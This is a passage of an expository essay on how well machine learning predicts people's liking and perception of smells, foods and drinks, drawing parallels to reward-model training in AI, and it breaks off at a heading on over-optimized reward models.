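Some of the remaining differences come from genes. Keller, Zhuang and colleagues studied androstenone, a musky steroid that some people find sweaty, others find sweet and some can't smell at all, in *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters perception*, the manuscript of their 2007 paper. They tested 337 human smell receptors in cells, one type at a time, and only OR7D4 responded strongly to androstenone. A common variant of its gene changes two of the receptor's amino acids, and cells with this version barely responded.

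The researchers then sequenced the gene in 412 New Yorkers who had rated 66 odors. People with one working copy and one impaired copy found androstenone weaker and more pleasant than people with two working copies did, and were less likely to call it "sickening". The two groups differed significantly in their intensity ratings only for androstenone and a closely related steroid, the same two odors that activated the receptor in cells. Seven people carried a variant that made the receptor more sensitive, and they tended to find both steroids stronger and less pleasant, but they were too few for a proper test.

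This is good evidence that a stable, physical difference between people can change what they like, but it is much weaker for predicting one person's response. Some people with two impaired copies could smell androstenone, and some with two working copies couldn't. In *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone*, people who could and couldn't smell it did not differ significantly in their OR7D4 genes. Among the 49 who could, carriers of the impaired variant again rated it more pleasant, but there were only 11 of them.

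In 1,000 Han Chinese participants, Li's team found that the impaired OR7D4 variant explained 2.5% of the variance in how people ranked androstenone's intensity. The largest effect they found was for beta-ionone, an odorant in violets. A variant in another receptor, OR5A1, explained 22% of the variance in how intense people found it in China and 32% in New York. Every gene variant they linked to pleasantness also affected intensity, so genes may change liking largely by changing how strong a smell seems.

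### When the average describes nobody

A musk might split a panel the way cilantro can, with half rating it 80 and half rating it 20. A learner trained to minimize squared error would predict the panel mean of 50, although nobody gave that rating. That prediction is off by 30 for everyone, so its average squared error is 900. Predicting 80 would be exactly right for half the panel and off by 60 for the rest, for an average squared error of 1,800. The average absolute error is 30 for both predictions, so the learner predicts the middle because developers score it by squared error.

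Now suppose everyone rates a second perfume at 55. A company that follows the means will drop the musk and sell only the second perfume. If it sold both and each customer chose her favorite, half would choose the musk, which they rate at 80, and half would choose the second perfume, for an average rating of 67.5. The mean suits decisions that people have to share, such as choosing a scent for a hotel lobby, where the second perfume is still the better choice.

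The average rating of an odor can fall where few or no people rated it. In *Repeated exposure to odors induces affective habituation of perception and sniffing*, the first ratings of anise averaged 40.5, but fourteen people rated it between 1 and 31, twelve rated it between 47 and 100, and nobody rated it in between. The researchers had picked anise partly because people disagree about it. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* reports that Hadza participants gave the smell of fish an average of 48.5, with a standard deviation of 47.9. The standard deviation can hardly exceed 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, so nearly everyone must have answered near 0 or near 100. The Hadza participants were sharply divided about the smell, not indifferent to it as the average suggests. If they answered on a scale with very few steps, as the Hadza did for Sorokowski's team, the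 scale itself caused some of the division.

### The same fault in reward models

Reward models usually learn from comparisons rather than ratings, and pooling comparisons loses even more information than pooling ratings does. If half of the raters prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, the standard formula gives both answers the same score, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

When preferences split unevenly, a reward model trained on comparisons can favor the answer with the lower average rating. Suppose 60% of people would rate answer A at 60 and answer B at 55, while the other 40% would rate A at 0 and B at 55. The average is 36 for A and 55 for B, so a panel mean would favor B. But comparisons record only which answer each person chose, not how strongly they feel, and 60% chose A. To reproduce that percentage, the reward model scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about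 0.41. Training then pushes the system toward A, which 40% of people hate and the rest only slightly prefer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyze this problem in general. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the learner's input, such as who is judging or what they want the answer for. They prove that with hidden context, the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. That ranking can differ from the order of average satisfaction, as it does in the example. The OR7D4 gene is hidden context for a molecular model because the model receives the structure of androstenone but no information about the rater's receptors.

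Newer methods try to recover what pooling loses. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a mixture of reward models to ordinary pooled comparisons, then adjusts each model's weight to the context. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) treats each person's reward model as a weighted sum of a few shared ones, and estimates a new user's weights from about ten responses.

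### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to predict the spread of people's ratings as well as their average, as the DREAM contest asked teams to do. For the divisive musk, a good learner would output a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 30, and for a smell that everyone finds neutral, perhaps 50 and 5. The hotel could then avoid the musk, but the two numbers don't show how the ratings are distributed. If 30% of people rated a smell at 4 and 70% rated it at 70, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same as for the musk.

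Siththaranjan's team do something similar for reward models. Their method predicts a range of scores for each answer, so a developer can reject answers that might score very badly with some raters. In their tests, rejecting these answers made a chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

A perfume seller still can't work out from a predicted spread which customers will like the musk. She also needs information about each customer, such as the customer's genes or earlier ratings. The table compares how much each kind of information would improve the prediction for the invented musk. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a single rating has an inconsistency of about 15 points and that a person's tastes for two related smells correlate at 0.5. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error in predicting a customer's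 stable liking.

| What the learner knows about the customer | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with or without a predicted spread | 30 |
| A gene that explains 2.5% of the variance | 29.6 |
| A gene that explains 32% of the variance | 25 |
| One rating of a related smell | 27 |
| Ten ratings of related smells | 23 |
| One rating of the musk itself | 13 |

Given a customer's single rating of the musk, the best prediction lies 80% of the way from the panel mean to that rating. If the panel mean is 50 and she rates the musk 80, the prediction is 74. Her ratings of other smells help less, and only to the extent that her liking for them is related to her liking for the musk. If liking one musk were unrelated to liking another, even a hundred ratings of other musks would leave the error at 30. Methods that learn a new user's preferences from ten responses likewise assume that people's preferences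 vary along a few shared dimensions.

The gene figures in the table overstate how well genes predict liking, because Li's percentages are for intensity. One advantage of genotype is that it can provide some information about smells a person has never tried. But by 2022, researchers had found only 15 cases in which a receptor gene variant matched differences in perception and the receptor also responded to the odor in cells, though humans have about 400 working odor receptors.

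A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a genotype is probably a user profile with facts such as age and country. The research on smell gives little reason to expect such profiles to predict preferences well, but the 6% figure for culture can't be applied to values. The people in Arshamian's study all had the same basic olfactory anatomy, and they weren't asked about religion or politics, on which countries may differ far more than they do on smells.

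## New molecules, mixtures and other laboratories: where predictions hold

The first DREAM contest tested models on molecules that were not in their training data. However, the same people had rated both sets of molecules, in the same laboratory, on the same scales and at doses chosen by the same researchers. A model can do well on such a test by learning patterns that hold only under those conditions.

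Suppose a laboratory presents every sulfur compound at a strong dose, and people dislike them all. A model trained on these ratings will predict that sulfur compounds smell bad, and it will be right about the ones held back from training. But some sulfur compounds smell pleasantly fruity at low doses. The model would be wrong about these in a laboratory that diluted its samples more, and testing it on held-out samples from the first laboratory could not reveal the problem.

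A good score on held-out data shows that a model can predict more data of the same kind. To find out whether it has learned what people perceive, researchers have to test it under different conditions, such as on another laboratory's ratings, on mixtures instead of single molecules, or at different concentrations.

### Another laboratory

Huang and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*, checked several general-purpose descriptions of molecules against two sets of human ratings, Keller and Vosshall's from New York and Bierling's from Germany. Two of the descriptions came from MoLFormer and ChemBERTa, which are encoders, or networks that turn a molecule into a list of numbers. Both learned to do this from large collections of chemical structures, without any information about smell.

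Because none of the numbers in an encoder's list stands for pleasantness, the researchers compared distances between odorants rather than comparing the lists with ratings directly. For each odorant, they took the average ratings of intensity, pleasantness and familiarity and put them on a common scale. Two odorants that differ by 1, 2 and 2 units on these ratings are √(1 + 4 + 4), or 3, units apart. The researchers calculated this distance for every pair of odorants, used a different measure to calculate distances between the encoder's lists, and checked whether both sets of distances put the pairs in the same order.

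Suppose people's ratings put odorants A and B at a distance of 1, B and C at 3, and A and C at 4. An encoder gives distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 for the same pairs. A and B are closest together in both cases, but the pair furthest apart is A and C in the ratings and B and C in the encoder. The correlation between the two rankings (1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2) is 0.5.

Huang and Sun also randomly split each group of raters in half 1,000 times and compared the halves to see how stable the human distances were.

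| Agreement between distances | New York, 476 molecules | Germany, 73 molecules |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the raters and the other half | 0.743 | 0.855 |
| MoLFormer and the raters | 0.019 | 0.116 |
| ChemBERTa and the raters | 0.022 | 0.127 |
| Standard chemical properties and the raters | 0.039 | 0.033 |
| Structural fingerprints and the raters | 0.056 | 0.158 |

The descriptions matched people's ratings poorly, and the encoders did no better than fingerprints, a much older method. The two halves of each group agreed well, so inconsistent ratings can't explain these results.

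However, both halves of a group smelled the same samples and followed the same instructions, so the agreement between them includes any effects peculiar to the laboratory. When Huang and Sun compared the New York and German distances for the 63 molecules used in both studies, the correlation was only 0.331, with a plausible range of about 0.20 to 0.51. A model that reproduced the New York distances perfectly would score only 0.331 on the German ones, which makes the fingerprints' 0.158 look less bad.

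The two studies differed in their raters, dilutions and procedures, and the audit can't show which of these differences mattered. The distances also combine three ratings, including familiarity, so if Germans and New Yorkers liked the same smells but grew up with different ones, their familiarity ratings would still lower the agreement.

An encoder's numbers can still be useful when its distances match poorly, because the distances depend on all of the numbers, while a trained formula can use just the few that matter for one rating. Huang and Sun therefore also tested whether adding MoLFormer's numbers to the standard properties and fingerprints improved predictions. For the New York odorants, the average error in predicted intensity was 13.37 with or without them. In the German data, adding them raised the error from 9.73 to 10.11, a difference that chance could easily produce.

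The audit did not test any model built for odor, so it is not evidence against the principal odor map. Such models have passed some tests in new settings, as Lee's network did with a newly trained panel. *System Understanding Olfactory Chemical Space* (2021) reports that its models of about 150 odor descriptors had a high success rate on both held-back chemicals and data from other studies.

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same raters is like comparing two halves of the New York group. The result may be a poor guide to how well the model would predict the judgments of people recruited and instructed by another company.

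### New pairs of mixtures

Researchers have far less data on mixtures than on single molecules. Tom, Ser and colleagues (2025), in *From Molecules to Mixtures*, gathered 865 comparisons from three earlier studies, in which people either rated how different two mixtures smelled or tried to tell them apart. The mixtures contained 1 to 43 molecules. The team's network, POMMix, takes each molecule's coordinates in a version of the principal odor map and combines them into one list of numbers for the mixture. It then uses the distance between two mixtures' lists to predict how different they smell.

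When the team held back a random fifth of the comparisons, POMMix's predictions had a correlation of 0.779 with people's judgments. But the three studies used only about 200 molecules in total, so most molecules in the test comparisons had also appeared in training. When the team held back certain molecules entirely, performance dropped significantly.

*With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (Dong, Wang and Tewari, 2026) reports a score of 0.786 on the same random splits with a much simpler learner, a series of small decision trees. The trees scored only 0.553 when given summaries of the two mixtures side by side, but reached 0.786 when given the sums, products and differences of the same numbers. The second version added no information about smell, so the low score came from how the researchers presented the data. They have not yet tested the method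 on unfamiliar molecules, where POMMix struggled.

POMMix also learned to reproduce a human error. In 63 of the comparisons, both samples were the same mixture, but people rated 60 of these pairs as at least slightly different. The network includes an adjustable offset that lets it predict a difference even between identical mixtures. When Tom's team set the offset to zero, so that the network correctly predicted no difference between identical samples, it predicted people's ratings less accurately. A perfumer checking whether two bottles hold the same scent would still want the zero-offset version.

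### The second DREAM contest

A second DREAM contest, held in 2024, set a harder test. Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances*. The organizers gave 26 teams 507 pairs of mixtures from the same three studies that Tom's team used, each pair with a measured distance from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (completely different). The teams had to predict the distances for 46 hidden pairs of ten-molecule mixtures. The organizers had measured these distances by giving 34 people three vials at a time, two of them identical, and asking them to pick the odd one out.

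Four teams tied for first place. The organizers then combined six of the best models into an ensemble by averaging their predictions. The ensemble's predictions correlated with the measured distances at 0.57, compared with about 0.37 for earlier methods. Because there were only 46 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.74.

Some of the hidden pairs were random, some were designed by hand to smell alike, and some were designed to be alike according to a chemical formula. Within each type, the ensemble's correlation was only 0.38 to 0.45, so part of the overall 0.57 probably came from telling the types apart.

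The organizers then retrained the models with different kinds of input. Some used only descriptor-based features, such as the odor map's predictions of how "fruity" or "green" each molecule smells. Others used only the remaining features, such as chemical properties. The organizers also tested the ensembles on 50 new pairs, which 16 people at another laboratory rated directly for similarity.

| Features used | 46 hidden pairs | 50 new pairs |
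|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | about 0.47 |
| Descriptor-based only | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| All others | 0.41 | near chance |

The rise from 0.57 to 0.61 is too small to mean much on its own, but the descriptor-based ensemble did better on the new pairs too. The ensemble without descriptor-based features clearly did worse, although the comparison was not quite fair. Two of the four winning models used only those features, so this ensemble had to leave both models out. The organizers had also chosen the new pairs to cover a wide range of distances on the principal odor map, which may have favored models that used the map.

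The new pairs are still a real test because the mixtures, people and methods were different. The descriptor-based ensemble did reasonably well on them, though its typical error rose from about 0.08 to 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale. People's average ratings in two sessions correlated at 0.74, which Satarifard's team treat as the highest correlation a model could reach. That limit is too low, as it was in the first DREAM contest. A perfect learner could reach at least √0.74, or about 0.86, so a correlation of 0.54 captures at most about 40% of the variance that a perfect learner could.

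The models also tended to predict middle values, overestimating the distance between mixtures that smelled nearly alike and underestimating it for mixtures that smelled very different. Most training pairs had distances between 0.5 and 0.8, so predictions near the average were usually close. The overestimates are a problem for anyone looking for a cheaper substitute for an ingredient, who needs accurate predictions for smells that are almost the same. On the 20% of new pairs that people found most alike, the ordinary principal odor map made smaller errors than either ensemble.

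### Averaging two smells

People's descriptions of a mixture may be easier to predict than these scores suggest. Mainland (2026), in *Predicting Odor Mixture Character from Chemical Structure*, reports that a trained panel smelled 432 mixtures made from 144 odorants. For nearly all the mixtures, the panel's description was close to a simple average of the descriptions of the components.

Suppose a panel scores two equally strong odorants from 0 to 5 on three descriptors.

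| | Fruity | Green | Sulfurous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odorant A | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Odorant B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Predicted mixture of A and B | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The averaging rule predicts a mixture that is moderately fruity, with some green and sulfur. It would fail if the mixture had a quality that neither component has, for example if a strawberry odorant and a caramel odorant together smelled of pineapple. Other researchers have reported such mixtures, but the rule predicted those equally well. Overall, its accuracy approached the limit set by the panel's inconsistency.

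This is surprising because odorants can interfere with one another at the receptors. *Stable olfactory receptor activation across odor complexity* suggests that this interference may be limited. For most mixtures in that study, the pattern of receptor activity closely matched the sum of the responses to the components, although some sets of receptors deviated from that sum.

As with ratings of liking, the averages may hide what individuals smell. If A completely masked B for half of the panel and B completely masked A for the other half, the panel mean would match the prediction exactly, although nobody smelled a blend. Mainland's result therefore supports averaging as a rule for panel means, but showing whether it holds for one person would require individual panelists' ratings.

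Mainland's team also used the averaging rule to design mixtures that imitate the smells of 24 foods. Chemists usually do this by identifying the molecules responsible for a food's smell and mixing them. For 18 of the 24 foods, the team's mixtures smelled closer to the food than the chemists' published versions did. If the two methods were equally good, averaging would do at least this well about once in 90 tries. The comparison may have favored averaging, because the team tried to match each food's description directly while the chemists tried to copy its composition. But a flavor company may care more about matching the description.

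The averaging rule has not yet been tested on mixtures as complex as natural smells. Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026) note in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors* that the evidence for averaging comes from controlled mixtures of two to ten components, while natural odors have tens to hundreds.

A third DREAM contest, in 2025, asked teams to predict such descriptions. According to DREAM Challenges, which runs the contests, the contest used more than 650 mixtures of 2, 3, 5 or 10 odorants, and at least 15 trained panelists rated each mixture twice on 51 descriptors. *Invitation to All Participants* (Song, 2025) announced a meeting that October where four teams would present their strategies. The organizers would also discuss how to split the data, how consistent the panel was and who would write the paper. They had not published scores by then,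 and Dong's team, writing in November 2026, still cited the 2024 contest as the latest result. The obvious comparison for the winning model will be Mainland's simple average.

### When the dose changes

Most of these studies avoided the problem of concentration by diluting each component until all of them smelled equally strong. Tom's team explain that when equal amounts are mixed, the most potent molecule tends to dominate. They expect POMMix to do worse on mixtures prepared in any other way. The ingredients in natural mixtures and most recipes aren't balanced to smell equally strong.

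If one component smells stronger than the other, a model can give it more weight. With three quarters of the weight on odorant A, the prediction in the example becomes 3 for fruity, 1.75 for green and 0.75 for sulfurous. Weighting doesn't help if A smells different at a higher dose, as grapefruit mercaptan does, turning from fruity to sulfurous. The model then needs a separate description of A at each concentration.

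Predicting the strength of a mixture is hard enough. *A quantitative framework for predicting odor intensity across molecule and mixtures* (Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) tested several rules on 260 mixtures. One older rule, the vector model, treats each component's strength as an arrow and adds the arrows at a fixed angle *α*. For *n* components that each have a strength of 1, the predicted strength is

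√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1) cos *α*).

If cos *α* is −0.3, two components have a combined strength of √1.4, or about 1.2, which is plausible because odors often partly suppress each other. For five components, however, the formula gives √(5 − 6), the square root of a negative number. Although the rule works well for pairs, the researchers left it out of their results because it failed in this way for mixtures of more than four components.

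The team also developed two models that use a curve for each component showing how its perceived strength changes with concentration. These curves matter because perceived strengths don't simply add up. Doubling the dose can make a faint odorant much more noticeable but may hardly change the strength of one that already smells very strong.

*Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (2026) predicts what a mixture smells like by weighting each molecule's predicted smell by its concentration, and reports a correlation of 0.931 between predicted and measured similarity. This isn't directly comparable with the contest's 0.57, because the two scores come from different sets of mixtures. By the noise-ceiling formula, a model should reach 0.931 on new data only if the measurements have a reliability of at least 0.931², or 0.87. The ratings of Satarifard's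 50 new pairs had a reliability of 0.74. Unless the measurements behind the 0.931 were unusually reliable, some of the match may be due to luck or to fitting the model to the data used to test it.

Practical tools still leave out concentration. *olBlend* (2026) searches for blends of molecules that match a description in words, but it handles only two molecules at a time, in fixed proportions.

### From words for molecules to smells of mixtures

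The descriptor-based features in the second DREAM contest came from models trained on words, mostly ones people had used to describe single molecules. Satarifard's team take the features' success as a sign that mixtures may not require fundamentally different principles from single molecules. On this view, predicting how each molecule smells is hard and combining the predictions is comparatively easy, and Mainland's averages support this.

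People may also judge similarity partly through words. Someone who silently labels both vials "fruity" may rate them as alike, and descriptor-based features would then predict the labeling rather than the smell. This can't easily explain the results for the 46 hidden pairs, because picking the odd vial out of three doesn't require words. It could explain some of the success on the 50 new pairs, which people rated for similarity.

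The features may also have helped because the contest had so little data. A learner can't work out from 507 pairs which of thousands of chemical properties affect smell. The principal odor map had already learned this from about 5,000 labeled molecules. The words were useful because they indicated which chemical differences people notice, information that the general encoders in Huang and Sun's audit lacked. This explanation seems the most likely to me, and it doesn't require smells to be organized like language.

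Reports about simple cases helped to predict judgments of complicated ones, which is encouraging for value learning. But smells may combine more simply than values do. For example, a surprise party involves both deception and kindness, and most people don't judge it to be halfway between a lie and a favor.

Even for smell, most of the evidence concerns what mixtures smell like rather than how much people like them. People who dislike sulfur on its own might still prefer a fruit blend with a trace of it, because it could make the blend smell more like real grapefruit. Huang and Sun did test pleasantness predictions for two-component mixtures of food odorants, but they had to discard 101 of 222 mixtures to keep the test molecules out of training, which left only 20 for the test. Adding MoLFormer's numbers to standard chemical properties slightly increased the prediction error, and adding ChemBERTa's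 reduced it, but with so few mixtures either change could be due to chance.

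## Designing food, drink and perfume from predicted liking

Predictions of liking can be accurate without helping anyone improve a product. A brewer can rank her existing beers by any chemical that tends to occur in popular ones, but to improve an unpopular beer, she needs to add a chemical that causes people to like it.

### What makes a beer popular

Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, attempted both tasks. They measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers in 22 styles, including alcohol, acidity and more than 200 flavor compounds. They also collected two sets of human judgments of the same beers.

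One set came from a trained panel of 16 people, chosen from 30 volunteers as the most sensitive and consistent at picking the odd sample out of three. The panelists learned to score 50 attributes, such as bitterness, on a seven-point scale, and they drank from black glasses without knowing the brand. When the team served 12 samples again at other sessions, 95% of the comparisons showed no significant difference. This is only modest evidence of consistency, because a test with so few tasters can easily miss a real difference.

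The other set came from RateBeer, a review website owned by a branch of the brewer AB InBev. The beers averaged about 900 reviews each, though at least one had only six. The team rescaled each reviewer's scores before averaging them, so that generous reviewers wouldn't count for more. They also extracted flavor words from about 180,000 written reviews.

The panel and the public reviewers largely agreed about how bitter, sweet or malty a beer was, but their overall liking scores correlated at only 0.29. Part of the reason is that the reviewers knew what they were drinking. Their scores correlated with the beer's price at 0.49, compared with 0.19 for the panel. Reviewers can also see earlier scores, and most are enthusiasts who prefer specialty beers to lagers. Both scores might differ from an ordinary supermarket customer's, because the public score comes from enthusiasts who know the beer's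 name, price and reputation, and the panel score comes from a few trained people judging only the beer itself.

Schreurs's team trained ten kinds of learner on 175 of the beers and tested them on the other 75. The team scored the predictions by *R*², the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. A perfect learner scores 1, and one that predicts the average rating for every beer scores about 0. The table gives each learner's average *R*² over all the qualities it predicted.

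| Learner | *R*² for the trained panel | *R*² for RateBeer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Lasso, a linear formula that ignores weak predictors | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Neural network | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary linear formula | −4.13 | −11.02 |

The ordinary linear formula fitted the training beers perfectly but failed on new ones, because it had far more adjustable weights than beers to learn from. Gradient boosting, which did best overall, fits a small decision tree to the ratings, fits each new tree to the errors that remain, and adds up the trees' outputs.

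For overall liking alone, gradient boosting scored 0.67 on the public reviews and 0.09 on the panel. Schreurs and colleagues suggest that averaging hundreds of reviews removes noise that remains in a small panel's scores. Style probably matters too, because RateBeer's reviewers give low scores to non-alcoholic beers and high scores to sour ones, and a learner can recognize both styles from their chemistry. Adding each beer's style to the learner's inputs did not improve its predictions, which suggests that it could already infer the style. Some of the 0.67 may therefore come from predicting what enthusiasts think of a style rather than how they respond to a flavor.

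### Adding the compounds

The team used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from individual measurements. Ethyl acetate, which smells fruity and a little like solvent, contributed most to predicted liking. Ethanol came second and lactic acid fourth. The ranking also included ethyl phenyl acetate, which brewers associate with stale beer.

A compound can contribute a lot to predicted liking without causing people to like the beer. Ethyl acetate levels correlated with ethanol levels at 0.72, so the learner could have used either one in place of the other. Some of ethanol's importance may also come from the reviewers' low opinion of non-alcoholic beer.

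The team therefore added ethyl acetate, ethanol, lactic acid and several related compounds to a blond ale, and asked tasters to choose between it and the unaltered ale, both served in dark glasses. Significantly more chose the altered ale, and they found it sweeter, fuller and more alcoholic. The result was similar when the team left out ethanol, the second most important predictor, and when they added the other compounds to a non-alcoholic beer.

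These tastings had only 20 or 13 participants. A preference counted as significant only if at least 15 of 20 or 11 of 13 chose the same glass, so the preference was strong. The paper's summary refers to "improved consumer appreciation", but the tasters were trained panelists. The learner had used public reviews, so its advice carried over to different people who didn't know what they were drinking. It is therefore unlikely to have found only a prejudice about labels.

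The experiment doesn't establish how much the learner helped. The team compared the altered beers only with unaltered ones, so just as many tasters might have preferred a beer with extra esters (fruity compounds) chosen by an experienced brewer. The paper also describes the recipe inconsistently. According to the results section, the team raised the compounds to the 95th percentile for the style, but according to the methods section, they raised them to the average. The results section lists ethyl phenyl acetate, while the methods section lists phenethyl acetate, a rose-scented compound with the same atoms in a different arrangement.

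### A cookie recipe from trial and error

Schreurs's team collected all their ratings first and then used the learner to decide what to add. A team at Google instead used the ratings from each round of tasting to choose the next recipe. In *Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert*, Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues describe 144 experiments with chocolate chip cookies, 90 in Pittsburgh and 54 at Google's California headquarters. Their method, Bayesian optimization, is meant for problems in which each trial takes a lot of time or money.

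1. The team chose which ingredients could vary and by how much. At first, for example, sugar could range from 150 to 500 grams and the chips could be dark, milk or white chocolate. Flour and butter stayed fixed.
2. Google's optimizer, Vizier, proposed a recipe, and the team baked it.
3. In Pittsburgh, tasters ate a control cookie and then rated the new ones against it on a five- or seven-point scale. Each tasting produced about 31 completed forms.
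4. The team entered the scores. Vizier used them to estimate a score for every possible recipe, along with how uncertain each estimate was. It assumed that similar recipes get similar scores, so it was most certain about recipes close to ones people had already tasted.
5. Vizier proposed the recipe with the largest expected improvement, and the process began again.

Expected improvement is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best score so far, counting any result below that score as zero improvement. If the best score is 5.0, a recipe with an estimated score of 5.1, give or take 0.1, has an expected improvement of about 0.11. A more unusual recipe with an estimate of 4.8, give or take 0.8, has an expected improvement of about 0.23. Vizier would choose the more unusual recipe, although it will probably taste worse, because it has a better chance of beating the best score by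 a wide margin. If tasters score it poorly, the estimates for it and for similar recipes fall.

None of these steps requires knowledge of receptors, chemistry or why people like sugar. Vizier's statistical model covers only how scores vary with ingredient quantities. Golovin, Solnik and colleagues (2017) write in *Google Vizier* that a complex system acts as a black box once it becomes "easier to experiment with than to understand". Cookies fit that description, since a batch takes less than a day and a theory of cookie flavor could take decades.

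The method still needed people for more than scoring the cookies. In California, the cookies were part of the regular lunch desserts, and the food service insisted on being able to veto or edit recipes. Its chefs made most of their edits early on and later grew more comfortable with unusual suggestions. *The makings of a smart cookie* (Golovin, 2017) describes a follow-up with a gluten-free bakery, where two cooks picked ingredients such as cardamom and Szechuan pepper, and the system supplied the amounts. The cooks settled on a recipe after 59 test batches.

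The best Pittsburgh recipes contained noticeable cayenne pepper. The California recipe had little or none, and much less sugar than one of the two best Pittsburgh recipes. People in the two offices may have different tastes, but the baking, rating scale and setting also differed, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference in recipes. Tasters also disagreed about cayenne, and Kochanski and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing an average score was a limitation.

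### Osmo's claim of human-level smell

Osmo does for perfume roughly what Google's team did for cookies, but with far more data and a model meant to work for any scent. Le Fil IA's *Une start-up de l'olfaction affirme que son nez artificiel à base d'IA* (2026), a French summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes the system as of November 2026. At a laboratory in New Jersey, about 30 experienced smellers label samples with terms such as "hazelnut", "peach" and "marine". The company combines these labels with chemical analyses from spectrometers that run continuously. It reports more than 10 million human labels from about 70 trained raters in several countries, and 800 million "olfactory tokens" that describe molecules and their concentrations.

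The size of the dataset is hard to judge without knowing what counts as a label. In the study by Lee and colleagues, at least 15 panelists rated 400 odorants twice on 55 descriptors. That makes about 12,000 sniffs, or 660,000 labels if every score counts separately. If Osmo also counts every score, 10 million labels would be about 15 times as much data as that study collected. Osmo's website listed 5 million earlier in 2026, so the company has either doubled its data within months or changed how it counts.

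Founder Alex Wiltschko claims the system has "human-level olfactory intelligence". He says it detects and distinguishes smells as well as an average person and creates them about as well as a junior perfumer. The company says it beat the in-house perfumers of one of the world's largest consumer goods groups in October 2026. Le Fil IA doesn't report how many fragrances the two sides made, who judged them or whether the judges knew which side made each fragrance. A fair contest would need several assignments, equal budgets and blind judging by the intended customers.

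Osmo has described a test result generously before, writing that the network from the 2023 study had passed a kind of "Odor Turing Test". The network had only roughly tied with the median panelist, and it was predicting odor descriptors rather than liking.

The new system's demonstrations also don't test whether people like the results. When asked for a scent based on a Portuguese egg tart for men aged 18 to 23, it produced creamy, coconut and fruity versions, with formulas, in a few minutes. Le Fil IA mentions no test of whether men of that age liked any of them. Osmo's claim to have found eight insect repellents more effective than DEET is easier to check, because researchers can count bites.

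Le Fil IA says the human-level claim needs independent testing, but neither it nor Newsroom America, which also mentions doubts, names an outside expert. Osmo's heavy reliance on human judgments seems to be one of the more reasonable parts of its approach, although an earlier critic, Gilbert, wrote in *The Great and Powerful Os(mo)* that it was odd for a company built on AI. In Perfumer & Flavorist's *Can You Bottle a Smell Digitally?* (2026), Simon Niedenthal and David Kadish, who work on electronic noses, say sensor data means nothing until someone can relate it to human experience. A better objection than Gilbert's is that 10 million descriptions of smells may contain little information about which smells people want to wear.

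### Why the top prediction is usually too high

A system that can write a formula in minutes can generate thousands of candidates and keep the one with the highest predicted score. This search favors good candidates, but also those the learner overrates.

The effect is easiest to see when the candidates are equally good. In this invented example, people would give each of five perfumes an average rating of 60.

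| Perfume | True liking | Prediction error | Predicted liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −6 | 54 |
| B | 60 | +3 | 63 |
| C | 60 | +9 | 69 |
| D | 60 | −4 | 56 |
| E | 60 | −2 | 58 |

The errors add up to zero, so the learner is right on average. But a company that picks the highest prediction will choose C only because of the learner's error, and will expect a rating of 69 when customers will give it 60, the same as the others.

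Searching more candidates increases the expected disappointment. If every perfume has a true liking of 60 and the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the highest predicted score will average about 68 among 10 perfumes, 73 among 100, and 76 among 1,000.

Noisy tastings cause the same problem. The highest-rated California cookie averaged 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent", from roughly 56 ratings. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of that average would be about 0.16. The best of 54 equally good recipes would then score about 0.37 above their true average by luck alone. Kochanski's team also measured progress another way, but that measure relied on Vizier's own estimates, which peaked between 0.9 and 2.9 standard deviations above the average for random recipes. Tasting the winning recipe again would give a fairer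 score.

When candidates differ in quality, searching usually helps, even though the winner is worse than predicted. If true liking and prediction errors follow bell curves of equal spread, about half of the winner's predicted advantage over the average candidate is real, so searching more widely would keep finding better perfumes.

Picking the candidate with the highest predicted liking becomes a problem when prediction errors are larger for some candidates than for others. In this example, familiar perfumes have an average true liking of 60, and their true liking and prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 5. Unusual perfumes all have a true liking of 40, but the learner knows little about them, so its errors have a standard deviation of 20. The table shows the average result of picking the perfume with the highest prediction from each group.

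| Perfumes in each group | Best familiar perfume, predicted | Its true liking | Best unusual perfume, predicted | Its true liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 64 | 63 | 40 |
| 100 | 78 | 69 | 90 | 40 |

The company will usually choose a familiar perfume that people like when it has five of each kind to choose from, but an unusual one that they dislike when it has 100 of each. The learner is the same in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to include a perfume whose appeal it overestimates by enough to rank it first.

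The beer study contains an error of this kind. Above a certain concentration of ethyl acetate, the learner's prediction stops changing, even though too much makes beer smell of nail polish. The learner had no examples of this, because all 250 beers were good enough to sell and brewers keep such compounds within limits. The same problem occurs with methanethiol, which smells of rotten cabbage at high doses. Nothing in these predictions would stop an optimizer from choosing ten times the normal dose. Schreurs's team avoided the problem by choosing doses found in existing beers.

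### Over-optimized reward models

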